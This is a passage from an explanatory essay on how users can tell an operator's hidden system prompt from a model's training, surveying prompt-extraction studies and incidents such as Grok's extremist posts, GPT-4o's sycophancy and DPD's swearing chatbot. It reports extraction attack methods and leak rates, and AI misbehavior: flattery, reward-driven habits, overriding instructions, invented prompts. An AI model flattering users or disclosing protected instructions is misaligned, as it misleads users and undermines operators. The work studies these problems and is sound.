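An older theory, the psychologist Harold Kelley's *covariation model*, helps explain why even a careful user would struggle. In Kelley's theory, which Horstmann and Krämer summarize, people find the cause of a behavior by looking at three things: whether others respond to the same situation in the same way (consensus), whether the actor behaves this way every time (consistency), and whether the actor does so only in this situation (distinctiveness). If other models also recommend the store brand when they run the pharmacy's assistant, and this model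 does so nowhere else, the cause is probably the pharmacy. But the customer normally sees only that the assistant recommends the store brand every time, and this consistency could come from either the pharmacy or the model. Even an unbiased customer could therefore get the cause wrong, because they haven't seen how other models behave in the same role or how this model behaves elsewhere.

No published experiment appears to have varied an operator's hidden instruction and then measured who or what users hold responsible for the chatbot's behavior. The robot experiments varied what people were told about the cause of the behavior, and Shi and colleagues asked about blame without varying the cause. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues note that studies of prompting have looked only at the prompts users write, and they call for research on how people view system prompts.

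Simulated users would be a poor way to fill this gap, because the results would depend more on the model playing the user than on the chatbot. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) had language models play the user in thousands of conversations with an assistant and recorded how often those models attributed a mind to the assistant or to themselves. The rate ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% depending on which model played the assistant.

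An experiment with real people should measure liking as well as blame, since Horstmann and Krämer's participants excused the robot but still disliked it. It should also observe the same people using a second product. Neumann and colleagues point out that users develop their prompting habits in response to behavior that a system prompt has already shaped. A customer who learns from the pharmacy's assistant that "AI can't compare prices" may never ask another chatbot to compare them.

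## What extracted and leaked system prompts reveal

A customer who suspects the pharmacy chain of steering them toward the store brand could try to read the assistant's system prompt. The chain won't show it, but the assistant may disclose it, and people have posted many prompts from other products online. An instruction to recommend the store brand would suggest that the chain is responsible. Prompt extraction often works, but the assistant may invent the text, and even a genuine prompt may not explain the answer the customer got.

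### Why models disclose their instructions

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that a language model receives its system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one stream of text and must infer which parts have authority. Labels mark who wrote each part, but the model follows them only as far as training has taught it to. The pharmacy's instruction must be in that text to affect an answer, and the model can repeat anything in the text.

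Many operators tell the model to keep the prompt secret. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) investigated why this fails by examining attention in three small open models. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. When extraction succeeded, the models gave little weight to the instruction forbidding disclosure and much more to the user's request, starting with the first token of the answer. An exponential function converts attention scores into weights, and it magnified a slight difference in scores into this imbalance. The finding is a correlation, and the models were much smaller than those behind most commercial products, but a defense designed to restore the instruction's weight did reduce leaks.

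### How often extraction works

Yang and colleagues also tested 1,200 real applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. In all, 1,064 (88.7%) disclosed their prompts. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure. That doesn't prove such instructions useless, because the figure leaves out the 136 applications that kept their prompts. But suppose all 136 had one. The share of applications with such an instruction that leaked anyway would then be

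553 / (553 + 136) ≈ 80%,

where 553 is 52% of 1,064. If fewer of the 136 had one, the share would be higher still. The pharmacy chain could therefore expect only modest protection from a line telling its assistant to keep quiet.

An earlier study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), drew a random 5% sample from a catalog of about 349,000 custom GPTs; 14,904 of the sampled GPTs were still available. The researchers report that 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt leakage, or 92.9% in one passage. But their counts by category add up to only about 4,650 chatbots, apparently because they used only 200 from each of the two catch-all categories. Leak rates were between 88.5% and 95.3% in every category, so the smaller number hardly changes the conclusion.

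Serpa and colleagues tested models instead of finished products, using all 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalog as of October 6, 2026. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code and succeeded with 296 models, or 81.5%. Of the rest, 50 never disclosed it and 17 were unusable for the test.

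Many of the newest models were among those 50, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. In the last stage of the campaign, some 2,700 conversations with the remaining models produced only one more code. Progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-5 kept the code but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 disclosed it. Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that kept the code withstood only the methods they tried. Still, extraction may yield less information as operators move to newer models.

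The three headline rates look much alike, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as a leak | What the criterion could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Finished applications with unknown prompts | The developer's confirmation, or similar content in at least 7 of 10 attempts and agreement between two reviewers | Could accept a consistent invention |
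| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPTs with unknown prompts | A reply that an automated test scored as 1 and not 0 | Could accept an invented prompt |
| Serpa and colleagues | Models with a prompt the researchers wrote | The exact code, at least once | Misses partial or paraphrased leaks |

A chatbot that doesn't reveal its system prompt in response to one prepared message might still disclose it to an agent that keeps trying. Success also depends on which system prompts are targeted. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), the same technique worked on GPT-4 about 99% of the time with a collection of short prompts and 87% with a collection of long ones. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that a leak can be word for word, nearly so, or only equivalent in meaning. A study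 that accepts paraphrases will therefore report more leaks than one that requires exact text.

None of the researchers sampled assistants on ordinary company websites, so the rate for chatbots like the pharmacy's could be quite different. But they agree that operators can't count on keeping their prompts secret. When Yang and colleagues told developers about the problem, many of those who replied were surprised, because they had expected that users couldn't access their prompts.

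### Checking that an extracted prompt is real

A model can make up a convincing system prompt. The safest way to check an extracted prompt is to know in advance what it should contain. Serpa and colleagues could be sure of their leaks because they had planted a 16-character code of letters and digits. Such a code has 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible values, so no model would guess the right one. Outsiders who want to know what the pharmacy chain wrote have no planted code to look for.

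People extracting a system prompt can check the result by comparing several attempts. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that collects candidate texts and estimates how likely each is to be the real prompt. *Just Ask* relies on agreement between attempts, on the reasoning that a model's answers will vary more if it is inventing a text than if it is copying one. Where the experimenters knew the true prompt, agreement correlated at 0.94 with similarity to it. For commercial products, though, the paper warns that the score measures agreement, not accuracy.

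A model might invent the same text every time it is asked for its system prompt, particularly if the text is typical of such prompts. An operator can also plant a decoy. Yang and colleagues describe a defense that adds a conspicuous false instruction, for example that the model is a superhero who aims to save the world, in the hope that people will extract that and stop. A decoy could easily appear in seven attempts out of ten. In the researchers' tests, much of the real prompt still came out despite the decoys, but they had the real prompt to compare with. Someone without it might accept the decoy as real.

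Confirmation from a person who has the original is stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm leaks where they could find contact details, and used the seven-in-ten rule elsewhere. They told 368 developers about the problem, so they probably had to rely on consistency for many of the 1,064 leaking applications. For open-source products, anyone can compare the extracted text with the program's code, as Neumann and colleagues did for some of the prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

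Another test is to give the extracted text to the same model and see whether it behaves like the product, but a poor match is hard to interpret. Wang, Baumann and colleagues had this problem when they tried circulated prompts.

Mistakes in verification matter more for a single accusation than for a survey. If a few percent of the leaks that Ogundoyin and colleagues counted were made up, most custom GPTs would still be leaky. But suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether it has orders to hide cheaper products, and it produces a "system prompt" containing that order. The model may have made up the order because the question suggested it. If so, and the customer posts the fake prompt, readers will blame the chain, which can't easily refute it without publishing its real prompt.

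### What the prompts contain

The broadest analysis of prompt contents, by Neumann and colleagues, covers 1,309 prompts with an access date of July 2, 2025. Only 32 came from official sources: 17 Microsoft templates, 9 Anthropic prompts, 4 from xAI and 2 that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had used. The other 1,277 came from popular collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 1,107 were custom GPT prompts in a single collection, so 85% of the dataset covers one kind of product from one source.

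The researchers first coded 41 prompts by hand, line by line. They then used a language-model tool to find recurring concepts in the full set and sorted the resulting 240 concepts into seven topics. The pharmacy examples below are invented.

| Topic | What it might look like in the pharmacy's prompt |
|---|---|
| AI role and identity | "You are Rosie, a friendly pharmacy assistant" |
| Capabilities and domain specifics | "You can check stock but not prescriptions" |
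| Communication style and structure | "Keep replies short and warm" |
| Compliance, safety and security | "Send anyone who reports an overdose to emergency services" |
| Deployment and operation | "Search the product catalog before you answer" |
| Intrinsic values and principles | "Be objective and protect customers' privacy" |
| Response quality | "Answer the whole question and check your facts" |

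All seven topics appeared both in prompts for single-purpose chatbots and in prompts for general products such as ChatGPT. The most noticeable difference was in how much of the text concerned the AI's role or identity. When the researchers split the prompts into roughly sentence-length pieces, this topic accounted for over 40% of the pieces from single-purpose prompts and over 25% of those from general ones. Instructions about values and principles occurred at similar rates in both.

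The analysis gives no single figure for how much of a typical prompt promotes a viewpoint, because it splits the relevant instructions across several topics. It puts political neutrality and avoiding political discussion under compliance and safety, and objectivity under both values and response quality. None of the 240 concepts is named for taking a political side, although xAI's published prompts for Grok did include instructions on political claims. The share of a prompt that an instruction takes up is also a poor guide to its influence. Neumann and colleagues point out that an order as short as "be harmless" can carry strong intent, and that models don't always follow their prompts.

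The pharmacy's instruction to recommend the store brand doesn't clearly fit in the table either, because none of the seven topics covers the operator's commercial interests. This omission may have more to do with where the prompts came from than with what operators do, since Ogundoyin and colleagues suggest that custom GPTs gave their creators few ways to make money. A shop or a travel company has more reason to steer its customers, but such companies are hard to find in collections that enthusiasts assemble from chatbots they like.

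Unverified prompts could also make operators' instructions look more uniform than they are, because a model that invents a system prompt will probably invent an ordinary one. *Just Ask* reports that nearly all of the 46 prompts it extracted included instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Many operators surely do write this, but a model guessing at its prompt would probably write it too.

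Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model whose prompt tells it to be honest might be just as honest without the prompt.

### What a leaked prompt can settle

Leaks are most useful when the instruction is specific and the developer would have had no reason to train the model to behave that way. If a verified prompt from the pharmacy's assistant includes instructions to recommend the store brand and not to discuss competitors' prices, the customer has excellent evidence of what the chain wanted. An outsider who wants to test an instruction's effect can also see which sentence to remove.

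The absence of such a sentence proves much less, because an operator could also steer customers through a limited catalog, a filter or altered token probabilities, none of which need appear in the prompt. A customer who read a prompt without that sentence and concluded that the model itself preferred the store brand would still be mistaking the operator's configuration for the model's own preference, and would be more confident after reading the prompt.

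Extracted text can also mix the work of several companies. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8% of the leaking applications they examined, mostly on one platform, exposed proprietary rules for defending the underlying model against manipulation. A reader who assumes the application's creator wrote all the leaked text would blame the creator for rules that probably came from the platform.

A leaked prompt also goes out of date when the operator edits the original, sometimes in response to the leak. After hearing from Yang and colleagues, some developers removed private information from their prompts. One canceled the access key for a paid mapping service, which it had left in its prompt. The risk to privacy is a reason not to rely on leaks for transparency. Among the leaking applications, 2.9% exposed a developer's personal information, in some cases a phone number or home address.

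Few users will ever see the leaked prompts. GitHub collections of them had over 137,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, by the time Serpa and colleagues wrote about them, but the same paper cites a survey in which 34% of American adults, or tens of millions of people, had used ChatGPT by 2025. The collections also concentrate on famous chatbots and programming tools, so a customer with a question about one pharmacy's assistant would probably find nothing. Neumann and colleagues surveyed users about what they would like to know, but did not propose that people extract the answers themselves.

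Better defenses may reduce what leaks can reveal. Nayan and colleagues built a system that looks for suspicious patterns across a series of questions and blocks those questions before they reach the model. It kept exact leaks to 1% or less against two adaptive attack programs. Other researchers have replaced the written prompt with strings of numbers that affect the model similarly but that no person can read. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods on small models and scored the leaked information from 1 to 10. The averages were between 1.1 and 2.0, compared with 5.3 to 7.1 for defenses that only added words to the prompt. However, the methods also made the answers less useful, which may discourage operators for now. If that problem were solved, the pharmacy chain could configure its assistant without leaving readable instructions to extract.

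### A genuine text from the wrong layer

Even a long, accurate and consistent leak can mislead people about where a behavior comes from. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document describing its core values in late 2025, shortly after Anthropic released the model. People could easily have mistaken the document for a hidden system prompt, since they obtain those in much the same way.

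The document Weiss found was text the model had learned in training, not part of its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had trained the model on it. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution. It is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5.

A model can repeat a passage consistently either because the passage is in its prompt or because it has memorized it, so comparing several attempts wouldn't necessarily have shown which was true. Running the model without a system prompt is a better test. If the passage still appears, it must come from somewhere else, though that could be hidden messages added by the developer. In this case, the developer confirmed the source.

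Whether the text is in a system prompt or trained into the model matters in practice, because training affects other companies' products, while a system prompt for Anthropic's own apps would not have. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant ran on Opus 4.5 and a customer got it to recite a passage about taking care with medical advice. The customer might post the passage as proof that the chain had ordered its chatbot to be evasive. Even if the passage were authentic, the chain would not have written it.

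## Public incidents in which the layers were confused

When a chatbot embarrasses a company in public, the company often investigates and names a cause. People can then compare that explanation with what they first believed, which the pharmacy's customer never gets to do. The evidence for these explanations varies widely.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of Musk's social network, X, can call it into public conversations. On May 14, 2025, it began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. When users complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa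 again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Journalists mostly suspected the company. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) described language models as "reflections of the people who program them", and The Decoder noted that Musk had promoted the same claims. On May 15, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 the previous morning. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change circumvented its review process.

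The critics and xAI therefore agreed that somebody had configured the behavior. They disagreed about whether the company's leaders had wanted it.

The behavior started suddenly and stopped after a few hours, which fits a prompt edit and is too fast for new training. But a company can also switch between two finished models or change what the chatbot retrieves in that time, and outsiders couldn't rule out either because xAI did not disclose the altered text. When the company published Grok's prompts soon afterward, heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions and no evidence of political influence. But xAI had already restored the old prompt, so this result would be expected whether or not the company's account was true. xAI also did not identify the employee.

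Grok's explanations contradicted each other. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", Grok denied it. In several other replies, it said it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. The second answer fits what xAI later announced, so Grok may have been repeating its prompt. But a reader who saw both answers on May 14 could not tell which was true. A model can also claim to have secret instructions just because the user suggested it.

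In a related incident on May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the edited prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust as well. This explanation has the same weakness, because the article illustrates the prompt with text that came from Grok, which may have made it up. xAI did not clarify whether the two incidents were connected.

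### Grok and "MechaHitler"

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and recommending Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, so this time there was a public record. The table combines that record with press reports and xAI's account.

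| July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | xAI tells Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7, 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update brings old instructions back into use |
| 8 | Grok posts the extremist replies, and xAI disables it after the update has been live for 16 hours |
| 9 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
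| 12 | xAI adds a similar line |
| 15 | xAI tells Grok to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok |

The last three dates come from the repository entries that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) puts the deletion on July 8.

According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the code update had revived "deprecated instructions". xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which removal stopped the behavior, and identified three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok go along with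 extremist posts when it should have refused. NPR blamed a different line, the one about politically incorrect claims, and anyone who read the public prompt that week would probably have done the same.

The dates partly support xAI's account. The line added that weekend had been in place for at least a day before the code update, and the company probably would not have added a similar line on July 12 if it thought the first one had caused the incident. But xAI's statement included no rates from the ablations, so outsiders could not judge how much difference each line made. And because a change to other code brought in the old instructions, someone checking only the published prompt might have missed them.

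The prompt also can't be the whole explanation, because none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. That material had to come from the users' posts Grok was answering, from something it looked up or from its training. xAI emphasized the users' posts, but Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because models learn from unfiltered online text. He thought the changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce it.

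Musk's explanations differed from his company's. On July 9, he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a trained tendency. On July 12, within about a day of xAI's statement, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025).

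Musk and xAI could both be right, since an instruction can only bring out something the model is able and disposed to write. As a rough comparison, ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 also told it to match the user's tone, and it didn't start praising Hitler. However, ChatGPT was talking to one person at a time, whereas Grok was replying in public threads where neo-Nazi accounts were goading it. A better test would be to give the three lines to several companies' models and have them answer the same threads. If only Grok produced the extremist replies, its training would be a major cause.

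Some users took the extremist version for the real Grok. After the repair, one complained that xAI had lobotomized it. Grok replied that the company had fixed a bug, although a few days earlier the chatbot had described the name "MechaHitler" as "pure satire". The new explanation matched xAI's statement, which Grok may have been repeating.

Researchers can confuse these incidents too. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

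The name "MechaHitler" then reappeared through another layer, web search. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral stories about MechaHitler. A user who saw Grok give that name could easily have concluded that the July 8 instructions were still in place, or that Grok had believed all along that it was MechaHitler.

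xAI described a second problem in the same post. Asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could align itself with the company. This looks exactly like the result of a hidden order to agree with Musk. If xAI's description is right, there was no such order, and the model had arrived at the behavior by itself. The company responded by changing the prompt, which is presumably why it added the July 15 instruction about independent analysis.

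### Flattery, goblins and prompt repairs

When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, informed people blamed the system prompt, but the main cause turned out to be training. This is the reverse of the Grok cases. Willison (2025) first blamed the prompt's advice to match the user's "vibe", then added a correction after OpenAI confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a temporary workaround. Other observers also reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

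The age of the phrase is good evidence because, in the notation used earlier, *r*(*m*, *s*) rose when the model *m* changed and this part of the instruction *s* stayed the same.

OpenAI's explanation became more detailed over several days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account described how the update had passed review. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no test for flattery at that stage.

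That last admission limits how precise OpenAI's diagnosis can be. The company did not publish flattery rates for each of the training changes it suspected. It also reported that memory, which draws on a user's earlier chats, sometimes made the flattery worse, so two people using the same model with the same prompt could have been flattered to different degrees.

A sillier case from 2026 has better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Goblins were therefore about

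(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. On those figures, most people would blame the Nerdy prompt.

The prompt was only part of the cause. When OpenAI trained its models to perform the Nerdy personality, the reward signal tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, mentions of goblins increased in answers without the Nerdy prompt by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. So a tendency that began in training for one configuration became part of the model's behavior in others.

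OpenAI instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Users can therefore run the removal test themselves and see how often the model still mentions goblins. They could not do this with the altered Grok prompt of May 2025.

### Olive's mother and DPD's poem

xAI and OpenAI train their own models. The public has even less to go on when a retailer or delivery firm operates the chatbot, since it may not know which model is involved.

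In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its telephone assistant, Olive, had started talking about its family. When one customer gave a date of birth, Olive replied that its mother was born in the same year. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes another customer who said that Olive claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's "angry voice". This sounds like a language model making up a personal history, and Woolworths had announced a partnership with Google in January to make Olive more capable.

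The AI Incident Database's *Woolworths Olive* (2026) entry says Olive's stories about its mother appeared after it was upgraded to Google's Gemini. The Robin Report's *Woolworths' Chatbot Went Rogue* blames both the language model and old scripts. But according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026), the upgraded Olive had not launched yet. Woolworths said a team member had written the birthday responses several years earlier, and that it had removed them. If so, no model composed the lines about the mother, and they are not evidence of Gemini's values.

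The wording of the replies supports Woolworths' account. A customer reported that Olive claimed to have an uncle who was "one of the 1st ever fuel cells" and was born in the year the customer had just given. Attaching a fun fact to a date is a recognizable kind of human joke. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that anything resembling a birth date triggered a line from an old decision tree, a program that picks prepared answers. The script doesn't clearly explain everything, though. Customers also complained of fake typing sounds, and Gal describes pricing errors that he attributes to a weak connection between the language model and current prices.

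A Woolworths customer might therefore have heard two faults in one call, a joke that an employee wrote and a price that the model got wrong. Both would have come from the same voice, under the name Olive.

The evidence about the delivery firm DPD is thinner. In January 2024, a British customer named Beauchamp, who could not get help with a missing parcel, asked DPD's chatbot for a poem about how bad the company was. The chatbot wrote one in which it called itself "useless at providing help". It also replied that it wasn't allowed to swear, but later swore when he asked it to. Fortune (2024) reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the service.

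DPD did not say what the update had changed. The update might have deleted a restriction from the prompt, disconnected a filter or switched to a model that was easier to persuade to ignore its instructions. Since the chatbot still mentioned a ban on swearing, the ban had probably survived in some form, and the model's tendency to please the user may have overridden it. But the chatbot could also have invented the ban.

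Beauchamp asked the chatbot for both the swearing and the poem, so neither was an unprompted expression of its views. Fortune quotes a user on X who blamed companies that "implement ChatGPT based technology without a clue". The user was accusing DPD of carelessness, but also assumed that OpenAI had developed the model. DPD did not name a developer in the statement Fortune quotes. If the user was wrong, OpenAI took some of the embarrassment for another company's model.

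### DeepSeek's website and its weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chatbot that became known for avoiding subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Chinese rules require public AI services to restrict political content, but a provider can comply by training the model, filtering the service or both. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so researchers can study this behavior with and without the company's service around the model.

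*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports blocking that was separate from the models. The researchers put 80 sensitive questions to the websites of DeepSeek and four other companies, asking each question five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server. DeepSeek's website consistently blocked the same questions at the input stage. Across the five services, filters also acted on searches and finished text. Sometimes the user's computer received a nearly complete answer that the browser never displayed, because another program had hidden it after the model answered.

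The private copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Naseh and colleagues tested had no such filter but still censored questions, 97.3% of the time with a standard statement praising or defending China. It also left blank the space where it normally writes out its reasoning.

| How researchers reached DeepSeek | What happened to sensitive questions | What that indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Company website, model V3 | The service blocked some questions outright | A filter outside the model |
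| Programming interface, model R1 | 12 of 646 got an error or a blank reply, and 72 got an answer that avoided the topic | Probably a filter for the errors, unclear for the rest |
| Private copy, model R1 | About 10,000 questions got a standard statement or a refusal | Training |

The middle row comes from *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), which asked R1 in Mandarin about topics that Chinese authorities had censored. In the 72 evasive cases, R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's key words. The private copy had typically skipped the reasoning altogether. Something in DeepSeek's online service could have interfered between the reasoning and the answer, but Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's documentation doesn't settle whether anything does. The difference could also come from the different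 language and questions. The three experiments also used two different models, so subtracting one row from another wouldn't show how much of the censorship is due to filters.

Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of a model. They compared requests that differed only in the country involved and found that Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China. The gap appeared even among models with downloadable weights, although the experiments could not separate the effects of training from those of filters.

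Suppose a travel company runs R1 on its own servers, and a customer who asks about the history of Taipei gets a statement about Chinese sovereignty. The customer may well blame the company, though it wrote no such instruction. Lin reports that independent groups have retrained or edited R1 to answer these questions, so the company could have avoided the problem by choosing or making a modified version. Even the private copy therefore shows only the results of DeepSeek's training, not a fixed essence of the model.

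### Choosing a convenient layer

Outside researchers supplied the evidence about DeepSeek. In the other incidents, most of the explanation came from the company that had been embarrassed.

| Incident | What the company blamed | What it did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorized prompt edit | Reversed it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions revived by a code update | Removed them |
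| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A combination of training changes | Restored the earlier model |
| DPD, January 2024 | An error after an update | Disabled the AI part |
| Olive, February 2026 | An employee's old script | Deleted it |

Each company blamed something it had already removed. These announcements alone are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a company would say the same thing whether it had found and removed the true cause or just wanted to close the matter.

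For a company that both trains and operates a chatbot, the system prompt is especially convenient to blame, because the company can fix it in minutes and attribute the mistake to one employee. Blaming the training would imply that every other product using the model might have the same fault, and that fixing it could take months. xAI had already blamed an employee in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval.

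OpenAI's account of the flattery is more credible because the company blamed its own training, even though one of its employees had already blamed the system message. OpenAI also admitted that it had released the update despite some testers' doubts. Blaming a model isn't always so damaging to a company, however. When Musk complained about the foundation model in July, he added that the next one should be much better.

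Woolworths had a reason to prefer the old script as the explanation. That same week, it had told investors that its partnership with Google would turn Olive into a "market-leading" shopping companion, and a rambling language model would have been bad publicity for that plan. The script explanation is still probably right, given the fuel-cell joke and Mediaweek's report that the upgrade hadn't launched. Google could also have objected if Woolworths had falsely blamed Gemini. When one company is both developer and operator, no second company has its own records and a reason to correct a false account.

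xAI's published prompts only partly replace such a check. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, as it once had, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or adjusted output probabilities. A change in the posts that Grok retrieved might also explain it. The prompt could not show which of these had happened, and when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other ways of controlling Grok, its co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

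## Proposals for telling users about hidden instructions

So far the pharmacy's customer has had to rely on leaks, outside tests and companies' explanations after something went wrong. The chain could instead disclose the instructions it gave its assistant. Two model developers already publish system prompts for their own chatbots, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed other kinds of disclosure. Some would help the customer much more than others to distinguish the chain's choices from the model's.

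### What companies publish now

In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers. It found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none.

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024 and keeps dated copies of earlier versions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and describes a long new passage on copyright. In one of the passage's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognizes Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and got almost the same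 reply, including the axolotl. A parent who got this refusal might think the model had become strict about cartoon characters. The published prompt suggests that the refusal comes from an instruction for Anthropic's own apps, which another company's product on the same model wouldn't have.

The published text omits the versions for chats with web search and, as Willison found, the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products. He also noticed that the new prompt no longer mentioned Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation. When he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt when certain features are on. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it uses other, unpublished versions. Someone who searched the published prompt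 for those rules wouldn't find them and might conclude that they came from training.

xAI began publishing in May 2025, after the "white genocide" incident. By November its collection covered Grok on the company's website and on X, and also the text that xAI inserts when operators use Grok through its programming interface. That last item is unusual, because it shows operators a layer that can otherwise be invisible to them. But xAI last updated the collection on November 18, 2025, according to a copy of its GitHub page from September 2026, although it had updated other projects that same month. It has released newer models since, so the prompts probably don't describe the current Grok. xAI did include a system prompt when it released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, as Willison found.

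The collection was incomplete even while xAI was updating it. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines the company blamed for the "MechaHitler" posts was missing from the published history. xAI was copying prompts to the site by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

None of this covers the pharmacy's assistant. OpenAI encourages operators to be open but doesn't require it, and Anthropic expressly lets them keep their prompts confidential. The chain could license a model from the developer with the best record on publishing prompts and still not publish its own.

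### What users say they want

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking users of AI. Of these, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected as much and 11.9% were unaware. The same stage of the survey explained system prompts with real examples, so some of the 45% may have thought they had suspected this only after it was explained to them.

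When asked about transparency, 67.9% of participants definitely wanted some, and another 21.1% said it depended on the situation. Several wanted to see the prompt when a chatbot gave legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refused a harmless request. About 73% agreed that disclosure carries security risks, but most of them must have wanted some disclosure anyway.

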